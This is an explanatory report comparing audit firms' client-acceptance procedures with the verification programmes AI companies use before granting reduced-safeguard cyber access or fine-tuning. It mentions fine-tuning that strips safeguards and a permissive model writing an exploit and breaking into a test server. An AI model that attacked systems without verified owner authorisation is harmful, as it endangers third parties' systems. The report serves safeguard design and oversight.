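# Vetting customers for powerful AI models with the client acceptance practice of audit firms

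## What is client acceptance, and why compare it with access to AI models?

Client acceptance is an audit firm's decision whether to take on a client or a piece of work. Before a firm agrees to audit a company, it must assess the people who own and run the company, how risky the work looks, and whether the firm itself is fit to do it. The firm records what it asked and found, and reconsiders the decision later.

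Companies that sell access to powerful AI models now face a similar decision. Some of their customers are hired to break into computer systems with the owner's permission, and want a model that will help them do it. In 2026 AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic began running formal programmes that check such customers before relaxing the model's restrictions. Audit firms have been making this sort of decision for much longer, and have sometimes got it wrong, so it is worth asking how much of their procedure AI companies could borrow.

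### What an audit is for

In an audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. Companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to publish audited financial statements for more than 90 years, according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2025) of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress set up the PCAOB to oversee these audits. It writes the standards, registers and inspects the firms, and disciplines auditors who break the rules.

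Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on an auditor's general responsibilities, the auditor seeks "reasonable assurance" that the company's financial statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but short of certainty, so the auditor's opinion is not a guarantee. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is big enough to matter to someone relying on the figures. The auditor is responsible for the opinion, while the company's managers remain responsible for the figures themselves.

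The people who rely on that opinion are mostly outsiders: current and prospective shareholders, bondholders, lenders and other creditors. But the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Two commissioners at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Lee and Crenshaw, called this an "obvious and inherent" conflict of interest in *Who Watches the Watchers?* in October 2020. They also quoted a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that the auditor "owes ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and stockholders and to the investing public.

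Auditors work largely from what the client gives them, such as ledgers, contracts and explanations from staff, so a dishonest client is more dangerous to them than a disorganised one. Honest mistakes tend to leave traces in that material, but a manager who means to deceive can forge a contract, order the accounts department to skip a control, or get a friendly customer to confirm a sale that never took place. The PCAOB acknowledged in an auditing standard it has since replaced that collusion, false documents and managers' power to override controls can defeat even a properly planned and performed audit. Crowe's *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit* (2026), an accounting network's commentary on the revised international fraud standard, gives much the same list and adds complex transactions.

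Once the work begins, the auditor must not assume that management is either honest or dishonest, and must test the evidence. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to withdraw or decline to give an opinion. But by then the firm has already committed its people and attached its name to the client. SEC staff, in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, describe auditors as gatekeepers for investors, and a gatekeeper can act most easily before signing the contract.

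### Acceptance and continuance

The PCAOB staff publication *Audit Focus* separates the decision to accept a client relationship from the decision to perform a specific engagement for that client. An engagement is one defined piece of work, such as one year's audit. A firm might accept a bank as a client but turn down the audit of a fund the bank runs, because nobody at the firm understands what the fund trades.

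Continuance is the later, repeated decision whether to keep a client. Suppose a firm accepts a family-owned builder, and two years later the family sells it to a holding company whose owners are unknown. The firm's original file now describes the former owners. Under the PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control*, the firm applies the same broad tests each time. They include client integrity, meaning the honesty and ethical record of the people who own and run the client, and the firm's own independence, meaning freedom from financial, business or personal ties that could bias its judgement. The firm should also have a procedure for handling facts it learns later that would have led it to decline the client at the start.

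The distinction matters at least as much for AI, because a customer who passes a check in March may still be sending requests from the same account in November, under new owners and with different staff.

### Frontier models and how customers reach them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers commonly sell access to such models through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on the provider's computers, and the customer's software sends it requests over the internet and receives answers. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, likened this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The provider can monitor how customers use the model, change the rules, and cancel their access. The developer cannot cancel the access of someone who has downloaded the model file.

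Shevlane's paper also gave the broader idea of controlled access the name "structured access". It proposed that developers keep hold of potentially harmful models and let people use them at arm's length, with limits on what they may do with a model and how they may alter it. Its early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which only approved users could access at the time, and its suggested controls already included vetting users.

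Fine-tuning access is permission to train a provider's model further on the customer's own data. A hospital might want this so that the model writes notes in the hospital's house style. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) cite research in which this happened even with datasets that looked harmless. They suggest that a provider might have an internal team receive and test the customer's dataset before training. A customer with fine-tuning access therefore needs scrutiny even if every request it has sent looks innocent.

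Safeguards are the refusals, classifiers (programs that score text for signs of harm) and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. OpenAI described its layered safeguards in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The company trains the model to refuse clearly abusive requests and uses automated systems to monitor traffic. When something looks unsafe, OpenAI may block the answer, send the request to a less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement, which can include human review.

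These layers also hinder honest people, so providers have started to offer reduced-safeguard access, which gives approved customers a version of the model without some of the refusals and blocks. Providers approve customers for this access, or for restricted models, through a formal process called a verification programme.

### One request, two senders

The hard cases are dual-use requests, which are useful for both protective and harmful purposes. Suppose someone asks a model to write a short program that tests whether a known flaw in a company's payroll server would let an intruder in. A tester hired by the company needs this program because managers may not pay for a repair until someone shows them that the flaw can be exploited. A criminal needs the same program and can ask for it in the same words. OpenAI, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), gave a simpler example, "find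 vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step towards a patch or a break-in.

The two people differ in facts outside the prompt: who they are, who they work for, who owns the server, and whether that owner agreed to the test. A closer reading of the prompt will not tell them apart, because the criminal can easily add a line claiming written permission.

Shah and colleagues list information that could help a provider recognise misuse, including the prompt, the model's initial response, the rest of the conversation, the user's earlier conversations, other users' conversations, and background information about the user. All of this passes through the provider's own systems except the background information, which the provider has to ask for.

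Banks already use know your customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and, for a business, who owns and controls it. US financial institutions must form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity, and they examine riskier customers more closely, for instance by getting a full list of a company's ultimate owners. Shah and colleagues propose similar vetting for people who want dual-use AI capabilities. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI includes KYC and identity verification among the "clear, objective criteria" it wants to use. It argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model.

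KYC alone does not solve the payroll case. A passport check can show that the sender is a real person, but not that the server's owner hired that person, so a criminal with a valid passport could pass. Client acceptance closes more of this gap because the audit firm also asks about the track record of the people involved and the nature of the work. The firm then keeps a written record, which can be called an acceptance file, of what it asked, what evidence it found, who decided, and on what conditions. This is the main reason to look at auditors as well as banks.

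Facts about the customer change the answer only for requests that are neither refused to everyone nor open to everyone. In mid-2026 Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* separated "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities, which has legitimate defensive applications. Customers could not get the block on ransomware lifted by applying to the company's verification programme. Under the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, nobody needs approval to review code or patch known issues.

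### The two businesses side by side

| | Audit firm | Provider of higher-risk AI access |
|---|---|---|
| What is sold | An independent opinion on the client's financial statements | Use of a powerful model with fewer safeguards, or permission to fine-tune it |
| Who could be harmed | Investors, lenders and other creditors who trust the statements | Third parties, such as the owners and users of a system that the customer attacks |
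| What the seller must learn about the buyer | The integrity of owners and managers, and the risk of the work | Identity, purpose, and authority to do the work |
| What the seller can observe afterwards | The records, staff and controls that the client opens up for the audit | Prompts, outputs and usage patterns, where the provider keeps them; little of what the customer does elsewhere |

The largest difference is that an auditor inspects its client, while an AI provider gives its customer a powerful tool. An audit firm that accepts a dishonest client by mistake can still discover the problem during the audit, but an AI provider may give a malicious customer what they wanted on the first day. False accounts with a clean audit opinion also benefit the client only if other people believe them, whereas working attack code can do harm regardless of what anyone believes. Accepting the wrong customer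 therefore probably does damage sooner in the AI case, although how much depends on what the customer could have obtained elsewhere.

The provider has one advantage over an auditor because it can monitor requests as they arrive and cut off access immediately, while an auditor mostly studies a period that has already ended. But the provider's monitoring can be incomplete. OpenAI warned in April 2026 that access to its more permissive models might come with limits for customers who use "zero data retention", which means the provider does not store their traffic. It raised the same concern about customers who come through another company's platform, where it may see less of who is asking and why.

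Wrongly refusing a customer also has different consequences in the two fields. An audit firm that turns away an honest company loses a fee, and the company has to find another auditor. An AI provider that turns away an honest security tester may leave a flaw open for an attacker to find. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". That position is awkward for a company that runs an approval process, and it partly explains OpenAI's preference for automated checks over case-by-case judgement.

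Audit firms also have far fewer customers than large AI providers. An audit firm may have hundreds or thousands of clients, and the PCAOB treats a firm as large enough to need outside oversight of its quality controls once it reports on more than 100 issuers (mostly companies with publicly traded securities) in a year. An AI provider may have millions of accounts, most of them belonging to people who want help with an email or a spreadsheet, and no one is going to assess the integrity of each account holder. The comparison therefore concerns higher-risk access: reduced safeguards, restricted models, fine-tuning, and API use whose scale or purpose raises the risk.

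That is a far smaller population. In April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its cybersecurity programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, about as many as a large audit firm has clients. The kind of file auditors keep on a client looks easier to justify for the teams than for the individuals.

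## How does an audit firm decide whether to take or keep a client?

An audit firm runs a series of checks before it signs a contract, and repeats many of them every year it keeps the client. For audits of US public companies, the PCAOB's *QC 1000* covers what the firm must be able to judge, and a separate standard, *AS 2610*, covers the questions it should ask the previous auditor. Each firm designs much of the rest of the process itself.

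### The rules and their dates

*QC 1000* takes effect on 15 December 2026. It was originally due to start a year earlier, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), but the PCAOB postponed it and kept its older quality control standards in force for the extra year. In September 2026 the PCAOB amended the new standard. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), and the start date did not change (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*). The changes listed in the PCAOB's announcement (2026) include dropping outside oversight of the largest firms' quality controls, but none concerns the paragraphs on accepting clients or on independence.

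Paragraphs .37 to .40 deal with acceptance and continuance. Paragraph .38 sets the aims. The firm should make its first judgement before or during its preliminary work on the engagement. That judgement has to fit the firm's ability to do the audit properly, which depends on several things:

- whether the firm is independent;
- whether the law permits the services, and whether the audit committee (the board members who oversee financial reporting and the auditor) has approved them where it must;
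- whether the firm can get at the company's information and staff;
- whether it has the people and other resources for the work;
- any other relevant factors in the particular case.

The firm also needs information about the engagement and about the integrity and ethical values of the company, including its managers and audit committee.

Only paragraph .40 prescribes a specific procedure. It covers bad news that arrives after the decision, and according to paragraph .39 it will not be enough alone. So a firm cannot comply by following a checklist from the regulator. It has to work out what could go wrong with its own clients and design checks for those risks.

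Paragraph 30 of the international standard, ISQM 1, sets out similar requirements. The UK edition, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Quality Management (UK) 1* (2021), has been in effect since December 2022. Workshop slides from SAICA, the South African accountants' institute, identify one requirement as new: the firm's financial and operational priorities must not lead to inappropriate judgements about whether to take or keep a client. The nearest equivalent in *QC 1000*, in its section on governance, is that the firm's financial priorities should support its commitment to quality. The international wording seems better placed, because it applies to the decision where the fee may tempt a partner.

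### What "reasonable assurance" promises

Auditors use the phrase "reasonable assurance" about their own firms as well as about a client's financial statements. A quality control system gives the firm reasonable assurance that its people and its reports comply with professional and legal requirements. IESBA (2026), the board that writes the international ethics code for accountants, describes the aim of ISQM 1 systems in similar terms.

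Under paragraph .05 of *QC 1000*, a firm has reasonable assurance when its system reduces the risk of failure to "an appropriately low level". As with an audit opinion, this is less than certainty. The PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* (2024) adds that the standard applies to each person and each engagement, so a good average across the firm is not enough.

None of this guarantees that the clients are honest. A firm that runs every check well could accept a company whose chief executive is lying, and its system would still meet the standard. The system could also fail the standard when every client is honest, if nobody checked who owned shares in them. If an AI company used the phrase for its customer vetting, it would be describing the quality of its process, and some bad customers would still get through.

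### Before the firm bids

A prospective client usually reaches the firm through a partner, who may then spend weeks preparing a bid. That work gives the partner a reason to want the client accepted. Some firms therefore have a separate team review the prospect before anyone bids. PCAOB staff described this in the July 2025 edition of *Audit Focus* as one of the good practices they had seen at auditors of smaller public companies and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or themselves).

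Other firms refuse outright any engagement for which they lack the expertise or resources, and some no longer accept companies in particular industries. Some have also stopped doing integrated audits, in which the auditor examines the company's internal controls over financial reporting as well as its financial statements. Refusing outright takes little time, since a partner can turn the company down on the first phone call.

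The staff did not say how many firms follow these practices or whether those firms' audits improved. The practices make sense, but the evidence for them is the judgement of people who inspect audit firms.

### Who owns and runs the company

Paragraphs .37 to .40 contain no separate identity check of the kind banks perform. This matters less for a listed company, because it already files public reports under its own name. It is harder to find out who controls the company now and why that has changed. *Audit Focus* suggests that the firm look for recent changes in ownership, management, the board and the audit committee, and find out the reasons for them. If a finance director left two months before the year end, for example, the firm would want to know whether she retired or left after refusing to sign a document.

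The firm then looks into the people who run the company. The PCAOB staff guidance lists sources such as the biographies on the company's website and in its proxy statement (the document shareholders receive before a vote), social media, press articles and background checks. *Audit Focus* also mentions the managers' qualifications, the company's past restatements (corrections to published accounts) and any material weaknesses (serious gaps in its financial controls). A weakness that managers have left unfixed for four years may reflect worse on them than one they found recently.

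This evidence is limited because the company wrote some of it and background checks mostly find people who have already been caught. A chief executive planning a first fraud will have a clean record and an impressive biography. The checks are still worth doing because they are cheap and some dishonest managers have a record of misconduct, but a clean result is weak evidence of integrity.

### The firm's own ties to the client

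The firm also has to investigate itself. Independence is a threshold test: in general, a firm that is not independent of a company may not accept the audit at all, however honest the company is. Under the SEC's general standard, an auditor fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not be objective and impartial. The SEC looks first at whether the relationship

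- creates a shared or conflicting interest between auditor and client;
- puts auditors in the position of checking their own work;
- has them acting as the client's managers or employees;
- makes them advocates for the client.

Suppose a firm's consultants built a retailer's stock-control system. Its auditors would then be testing figures that their own colleagues' software had produced.

In a firm with thousands of staff, it is hard to know what everybody owns and whom everybody works with. Paragraph .34 of *QC 1000* therefore requires the firm to keep an up-to-date list of "restricted entities", which covers all the audit clients of the firm and its affiliates, along with those clients' own affiliates. The firm must tell the relevant staff about additions at least once a month, and must check the list before it enters a business relationship, sells other services or agrees a fee arrangement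 that might affect its independence.

Staff must also check the list when they join, after the firm announces additions, before they change position, and before they enter a business or employment relationship. They must check it again before they or a relevant family member acquire a financial interest in a company. If a manager in Denver owns shares in a retailer that the firm's Boston office wants to audit, the manager learns from the list that the shares have become a problem. Some of these ties can be undone in time, so *Audit Focus* suggests considering whether a firm that is not yet independent could become independent for the relevant period.

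The firm must also collect certifications from staff that they know the independence and ethics rules and have complied with them. Staff certify when they join and at least once a year. They repeat the independence certification after a relevant change in their professional circumstances, such as a promotion or a move to another office. Personal changes, such as a marriage or an inheritance, do not trigger a new certification, although they can also affect independence, according to the staff guidance.

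A firm that reported on more than 100 issuers in the previous year must automate its search for problem investments, and smaller firms should consider it. The staff guidance describes two designs. In one, the firm's staff enter their holdings and software compares them with the list. In the other, the data comes directly from their brokerage accounts. The first design depends on staff reporting accurately and on time, which may be why some firms also audit a sample of brokerage statements.

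The independence rules are much more detailed than the rules on client integrity. Software can check shareholdings against a list of names, but a firm can't look up who will lie in the future. An AI company is likely to end up with the same imbalance, where the most precise rules cover the facts about a customer that are easiest to check.

### Asking the previous auditor

When a company changes auditors, the new firm has access to a much better witness than a press search. The previous auditor has seen the company's records and dealt with its managers under pressure. Predecessor inquiry is the set of questions the new auditor must put to the old one before accepting the client. Under paragraph .09 of the PCAOB's *AS 2610*, these should cover:

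- anything that might bear on the managers' integrity;
- disagreements with managers over accounting, audit procedures or similarly significant matters;
- what the old auditor told the audit committee about fraud, illegal acts and internal controls;
- the old auditor's understanding of why the company is changing firms;
- the old auditor's understanding of the company's dealings with related parties, such as its owners' other businesses, and of significant unusual transactions.

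The PCAOB staff suggest further questions about how the audit went, such as whether managers caused long delays, allowed too little time, or restricted what the auditor could do. Another is whether the old firm needed advice from outside the audit team on a contentious matter. The staff also suggest asking the company about its former auditor, for example whether managers knew of improper conduct during earlier audits. Asking both sides is useful because their answers may differ. A company might say it left over fees, while its old auditor remembers waiting six weeks for a set of contracts.

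The client has some control over what the old auditor tells the new one, because auditors owe their clients confidentiality. In US audits of private companies, the new auditor asks the company's managers to authorise the old one to respond fully. The ASB (2021), which writes the standards for those audits, proposed keeping that step and requiring the new auditor, once the managers had agreed, to ask specifically about fraud and suspected law-breaking. Under an earlier version of the PCAOB rule, the new auditor should also ask the client to authorise a review of the old auditor's working papers. Managers with something to hide can refuse permission, but a refusal is itself a reason for suspicion.

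The client's previous auditor may have closed or lost its PCAOB registration, or it may be unwilling to talk. Even an auditor willing to talk has reasons to be cautious, since a frank answer about a former client's dishonesty could bring a lawsuit or make people ask why the firm kept the client so long.

The new auditor also cannot treat a good reference as a substitute for its own work. It may use the old firm's working papers to plan its tests of the opening balances, but it alone is responsible for its conclusions. If it agrees to re-audit an earlier year, it must plan and perform the work as if the first audit had never taken place.

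### Time, people and expertise

An honest company can still be the wrong client for a particular firm. The staff guidance gives the example of a company with a significant subsidiary in a complex industry, in a country where the firm has no operations. Before accepting, the firm may need to check whether it can find the specialised resources there. Language, distance or local law could also prevent the firm from getting access to the records or people it needs.

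The engagement needs a partner with relevant experience and enough time, staff who are free in the right months, and perhaps specialists such as actuaries. It also needs an engagement quality reviewer, a partner or someone of equivalent standing who must review the team's work objectively.

Some firms use a scorecard to measure how much of a partner's time is taken. Each audit the partner already leads counts for a number of points, depending on its type, and a partner whose total exceeds a set limit has to discuss the assignment with the firm's leaders. As a hypothetical example, if a bank audit counted for eight points, a small manufacturer for three, and the limit were 20, a partner with two banks and one manufacturer would have 19 points. A second manufacturer would bring the total to 22, so the partner would have to discuss it with the firm's leaders before taking it on.

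An audit firm considers its own capacity when deciding whether to accept a client, because a firm that takes on more work than it can do properly will miss things, whatever it learned about the clients beforehand. The equivalent for an AI provider would be to approve no more high-risk customers than its staff can monitor.

### Grading the risk and approving the client

The firm then uses its findings to decide whether to take or keep the client. *Audit Focus* describes templates that guide this decision and include risk factors that may count against going ahead. A partner who favours a client could leave awkward facts out of a free-form memo, but a template with a box marked "previous restatements" requires the partner to put something in it.

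The staff guidance also suggests extra procedures, extra approvals or both for companies that meet certain criteria, such as a specific risk profile or industry. A firm can do this by grading each prospect's risk and requiring more senior approval for riskier ones. For instance, the head of a local office might approve a stable manufacturer, while a cryptocurrency exchange that recently restated its financial statements might need approval from a national risk partner whose pay does not depend on the fee.

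*QC 1000* does not prescribe the grades or the approvers. Paragraphs .37 to .40 do not expressly require sign-off from someone senior to the partner who wants the client, although another part of the standard calls for people who do quality control work to have the objectivity and authority for it. How independent the approval is therefore depends heavily on how the firm designs its process.

It is also somewhat unclear whose risk the firm is grading. The staff guidance describes client acceptance as a way for the firm to reduce its own reputational, business and litigation risk. These risks often coincide with risks to investors, but an honest biotechnology company that may run out of money could look dangerous to the auditor simply because its shareholders might sue. AI companies could easily confuse risk to themselves with risk to others, by treating a customer who might embarrass them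 as one who is likely to hurt someone.

### The engagement letter and the file

If the firm decides to take or keep the client, it agrees terms with the company and sets them down in an engagement letter. Under paragraph .38, both sides should understand the objective of the work and their responsibilities. The letter makes it harder for the company to argue later that it never agreed to hand over its records, though it can't make a dishonest manager honest.

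The firm should also write down why it accepted the client. *Audit Focus* includes in this record the firm's assessment of the relevant factors, any extra procedures it used to deal with problems, and any plans for monitoring the engagement. The last two matter because many acceptances come with conditions. For example, a firm might accept a company with weak controls on condition that a specialist tests its revenue figures, and the next partner may not know this unless it is written down.

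*QC 1000* requires a firm's records of its quality control system as a whole to be detailed enough for an experienced auditor who has never worked with the system to understand it and evaluate how its procedures operated. The September 2026 amendments cut the period for keeping these records from seven years to five.

### Deciding again each year

Each year's audit is a new engagement, so the firm has to decide again whether to keep the client. By then it has better evidence than in the first year, when it may have relied on press articles, because it can ask its own staff about the company. The staff guidance mentions the firm's history with the company, including trouble getting information or access and disagreements over accounting principles.

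The audit firm's own position may have changed too. The partner may have taken on more clients, a specialist may have left, or the firm's consultants may have started talking to the company about a new project. Firms that use workload scorecards apply them to continuance as well as acceptance. *QC 1000* also makes the newness of an engagement a factor in choosing which audits a firm inspects internally, so people outside the audit team may review a recent acceptance.

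### When the firm learns something later

A firm may learn bad news about a client between annual reviews. Under paragraph .40, it should have policies for when it learns something that "could have caused" it to decline the engagement, had it known at the time. The staff guidance paraphrases this as "would have caused", which is narrower. Under the standard's wording, the policies apply even if the firm is not sure it would have declined.

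According to the staff guidance, the policies have to cover information that already existed but that the firm didn't know about when it made its decision, as well as information that has emerged since.

Under a footnote, the firm counts as aware of information as soon as any partner or other principal is aware of it. Suppose a tax partner in Seattle hears that the chief executive of a shipping company that the firm's Miami office audits once settled a fraud claim abroad. The firm then counts as aware of the settlement, even if the audit partner in Miami has heard nothing. A sensible firm will therefore give its partners a quick way to share such information. The rule still has a gap, because a junior auditor's discovery does not count until it reaches a partner or other principal.

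Paragraph .40 does not oblige the firm to leave. The staff guidance lists several possible responses:

- discussing the information with the company's managers and audit committee;
- treating it as an additional risk and adjusting the audit to deal with it;
- consulting lawyers or others within the firm;
- withdrawing, and notifying the authorities where the rules require it;
- reconsidering the firm's own acceptance procedures.

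In the shipping case, the firm might talk frankly with the audit committee, keep the client, and do more work on the transactions the chief executive controls. If the firm found that the committee had known and kept quiet, withdrawing would seem more appropriate.

This paragraph may be the most useful one for AI companies, because a provider's main advantage is how much it can learn from a customer's requests after approval. The awareness rule would need changing, however, because a monitoring system or a junior reviewer would probably detect a problem first. A rule that applied only once a senior executive found out would waste that advantage.

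### Resigning

An audit firm still has obligations after it resigns. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year* lists the interim standards that apply until 15 December 2026, including one on notifying the SEC when the auditor of a registered company resigns or is dismissed. The company still needs an audit and will look for another firm, whose partners should then ask the previous auditor the *AS 2610* questions.

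## How do AI companies vet customers now?

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a verification programme for cybersecurity work and a separate one for the life sciences. Both cybersecurity programmes now have tiers, so a malware analyst faces lighter checks than a penetration tester.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak is the newer name for Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI added its two tiers, Blue and Red, in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to a break-in and checking that a patch works. Red covers authorised attacks, including penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says some may have Red "as an exception".

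The tiers also cover different models. A Blue customer gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra only for Red customers. Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. They need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which came out on 5 November.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives an example of how approving a customer changes what the models will do. The first prompt was a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With ordinary GPT-5.5, either a filter stopped the chat or the model declined and offered safer help, such as a tool for spotting vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The second prompt was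 a request to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built the attack and broke into a test server to show that it worked.

That second prompt didn't show who owned the address, so with a model this permissive, much depends on vetting the customer. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. That should help keep the model from going beyond an honest tester's job, but a dishonest customer can lie about the scope.

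### From the form to the decision

An organisation first fills in an intake form. Its headings, which appear in Lithuanian in OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, cover the organisation's identity, its main contact, its relationship with OpenAI and its professional reason for wanting access. The person who submits the form must also show a government identity document. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out what happens next:

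1. Persona, a company that sells identity checks, emails the organisation's contact to complete "Know Your Business" verification, the corporate version of KYC.
2. OpenAI runs its own checks on the organisation's eligibility and suitability.
3. OpenAI decides whether the organisation qualifies for Blue, Red or both, and confirms which models it may use.
4. The organisation's administrators switch on the access for particular users or projects.

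The suitability check is the closest thing here to an auditor's judgement of a client, but OpenAI publishes little about it. OpenAI lists four factors: identity and trust verification, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It also says that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access.

The "ecosystem" factor has no real counterpart in auditing. An audit firm considers whether a company is honest and whether the firm itself can do the work, but not how much the audit would benefit others. This factor makes more sense for an AI provider, because refusing honest defenders does harm. But it could favour well-known applicants, whose contribution is easier to see.

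After approval, reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for the people or projects that need them. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, staff who sign in through ChatGPT must then turn on Daybreak before making a request. Red organisations must also use single sign-on, where staff log in through their employer's own system, so an employer can shut out someone who leaves. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list.

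### Individuals and their keys

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key. The key is a small sign-in device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. The applicant must register at least two secure ways of signing in, including at least one physical key. Passwords and codes sent by email or text message then stop working on the account. OpenAI warns that someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may be unable to get the account back. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements.

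The keys guard against account theft. A criminal who takes over an approved account gets access with reduced safeguards without being vetted, and the provider sees the requests as coming from a trusted customer. Audit firms hardly need to worry about this, because a stranger cannot become an audit client by guessing a password. Having a key does not show that a customer is honest, and OpenAI says that completing the security set-up and identity check does not guarantee approval.

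### What the customer signs

Daybreak's equivalent of an engagement letter is an addendum to the customer's contract, in which the customer promises that its answers on the form are true and that it will report material changes. Giving a false or misleading answer, or failing to tell OpenAI in writing that an answer is out of date, is a material breach of the contract. The signer also declares that they have checked the answers with reasonable care and have authority to apply.

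These clauses let OpenAI act before anyone has proved misuse. If a customer wrote that it would test only its own servers, and OpenAI later finds that it sells attacks on other people's servers, OpenAI can end its access because the answer was false. The clauses are less useful for warning OpenAI, because a customer whose new owners have bad intentions is the least likely to tell OpenAI about them. Audit firms have a similar problem, but the PCAOB's rule on later information requires the firm to respond, whatever the client discloses.

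The customer is also responsible for everything that happens under its approved accounts and keys, and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects misuse. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, ask for more documents or impose new conditions. If a third party brings a claim against OpenAI because of use that breaks the terms, the customer pays, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. This gives an established company good reason to be careful about which employees get access, but someone who set up a company last month to misuse the model would probably abandon the company.

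Under additional terms, government users may use the access only for an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that the government has validated. For example, a defence contractor in this scheme can't use it to secure its own offices.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic at first chose which organisations could use its most capable cyber model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, roughly 50 partners had access through Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing important software. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). During this period, the company's Cyber Verification Program offered a single level of reduced safeguards on less capable models. In October, the programme changed to three tiers and added the Mythos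 models, so organisations could apply for them.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the restricted model, Mythos 5.2, shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale. The difference is that Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Vetting matters a great deal because approved customers get abilities that these safeguards restrict in the public model.

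| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
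| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

To qualify for Specialized Access, even a company that runs a power grid has to show that it has permission to test such systems and list the activities that Red Team Access does not allow. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data.

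### What applicants have to prove

Individuals show an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and an owner or administrator of the account must make the application. Everyone describes their security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for further evidence, which depends on the applicant:

- **An in-house team** that attacks its own employer's systems must show that the employer takes security seriously. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international security standard) would do, as would a scheme that has paid outsiders for finding flaws for at least 12 months. The team gives its name, leader and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also provides evidence of skill, such as professional certificates, published research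 or a redacted test report.
- **A government team** provides the same details about its staff, its authority and its skill, without the proof of a security programme.
- **A testing firm** needs one credential in its own name. This could be a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams, or a recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue.
- **A smaller testing firm without such a credential** must have been registered for at least a year, have public information about its services and employ at least two certified testers. It also supplies a redacted statement of work, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months.

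Anthropic prefers evidence that its reviewers can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or screenshot is usually not enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant. An auditor would recognise this preference for outside sources over the applicant's own claims. In-house teams can submit a SOC 2 Type II report, for which accountants test how a company's security controls operated over a period.

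Most of this evidence concerns skill, though. A certificate in breaking into computers shows that a tester can do it, and skill makes a dishonest tester more dangerous. An accreditation may be slightly better evidence of conduct, since the body that gave it can usually take it away. For the payroll tester described earlier, the most relevant item is a client's statement of work, because it connects the firm to a real, commissioned job. But Anthropic lists that only as one option for smaller firms, and it would cover a past job rather than the next one.

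A single CVE credit seems a light requirement by comparison, because a new firm might earn one by finding a minor flaw in an obscure program. But Anthropic says that matching a description on its list does not guarantee approval, so its reviewers may well ask such a firm for more.

### Seats, devices and stored data

The limits of 75 and 25 apply to people, and in Claude Console, Anthropic's site for API customers, every organisation administrator counts towards them. If a company exceeds its limit there, all its workspaces lose the reduced safeguards until it is back within the limit. A company can add people without applying again, but for Red Team and Specialized Access, anyone it adds must belong to the team named in its application.

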